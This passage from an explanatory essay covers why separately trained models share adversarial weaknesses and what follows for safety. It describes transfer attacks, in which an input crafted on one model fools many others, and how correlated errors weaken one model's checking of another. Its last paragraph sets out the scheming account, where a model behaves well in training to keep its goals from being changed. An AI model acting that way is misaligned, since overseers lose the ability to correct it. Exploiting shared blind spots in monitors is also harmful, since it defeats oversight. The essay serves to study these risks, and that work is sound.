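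Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether gradient descent can produce networks without these irregularities. Yudkowsky thinks they result from the method itself, while Christiano thinks they result from networks and datasets that are too small. Knowing whether separate training runs produce the same irregularities doesn't settle this, because larger networks could remove both the shared irregularities and those unique to one run, or remove neither.

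In 2024, Davis wrote that he thinks the later evidence slightly favours Christiano. He relies mainly on the experiment in which attacks on adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw. The changes had a total length of up to 30, compared with a distance of about 130 between two typical ImageNet pictures. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. This suggests that the robust networks' boundaries lie close to ours, at least in the directions that the attacks found. Davis concludes that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible, though he says that he is not an expert and that it may be too early to judge.

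Adversarial training may be hard to extend to powerful AI. A reader of Davis's essay points out that it requires a limit on what the attacker may change and correct labels for the altered inputs. A small change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows, but we have no similar rule for the actions a powerful AI might consider, and people can't label them all. Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Willison (2024), recalls that researchers found it very hard to develop effective defences even for image classifiers, though the task was simple and errors were easy to find.

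### One weakness in many systems

If separately trained models have much in common, safety research takes less work. Researchers can study a model whose weights are public and expect some of the results to hold for a private one. A laboratory that retrains a model can reuse its old tests, and a training method that corrects a fault in one model has a good chance of correcting it in the next. A method of finding a harmful feature may also carry over, but the exact change to the activations that suppresses the feature usually won't, because hidden units aren't in the same order in different models.

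The same similarity lets one weakness cause failures in many systems at once. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. If these systems share weaknesses, someone can find a harmful input on a model they control, then use it on many others. That input would usually fail on the others if each system had its own weaknesses.

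Shared errors also limit how well one model can check another. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a second, equally accurate model approves an answer when it would have given the same one. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1% of the questions, so the second model approves wrong answers to at most 1%. If it makes the same mistake on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, it approves wrong answers to 6% of all questions. Adding a third model that makes the same mistakes would hardly help. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct only if the models would probably make different mistakes.

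Developers can choose a checking model that differs more from the one it checks. A model trained with only a different random seed still shares many of the other model's weaknesses, and a copy shares all of them. Changing the architecture, the training data and the training objective should help more, since adversarial examples transfer less often between image classifiers that differ in these ways. But the more a checking model differs, the less its developers can rely on what they have learned about other models, so they have to test it separately. It also has to be accurate enough to detect the other model's mistakes, and more accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes.

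Similar solutions could matter for scheming too. In the usual account, a model behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals, and Carlsmith doubts that good behavior would reliably protect them. But if separate runs tended to produce models with similar goals, a model would have less need to protect its own, because later models would probably pursue much the same ends. Carlsmith lists this among the alternatives to the usual account that worry him most. It requires different runs to converge on the same goals, and similar errors or internal features are at best indirect evidence of that.
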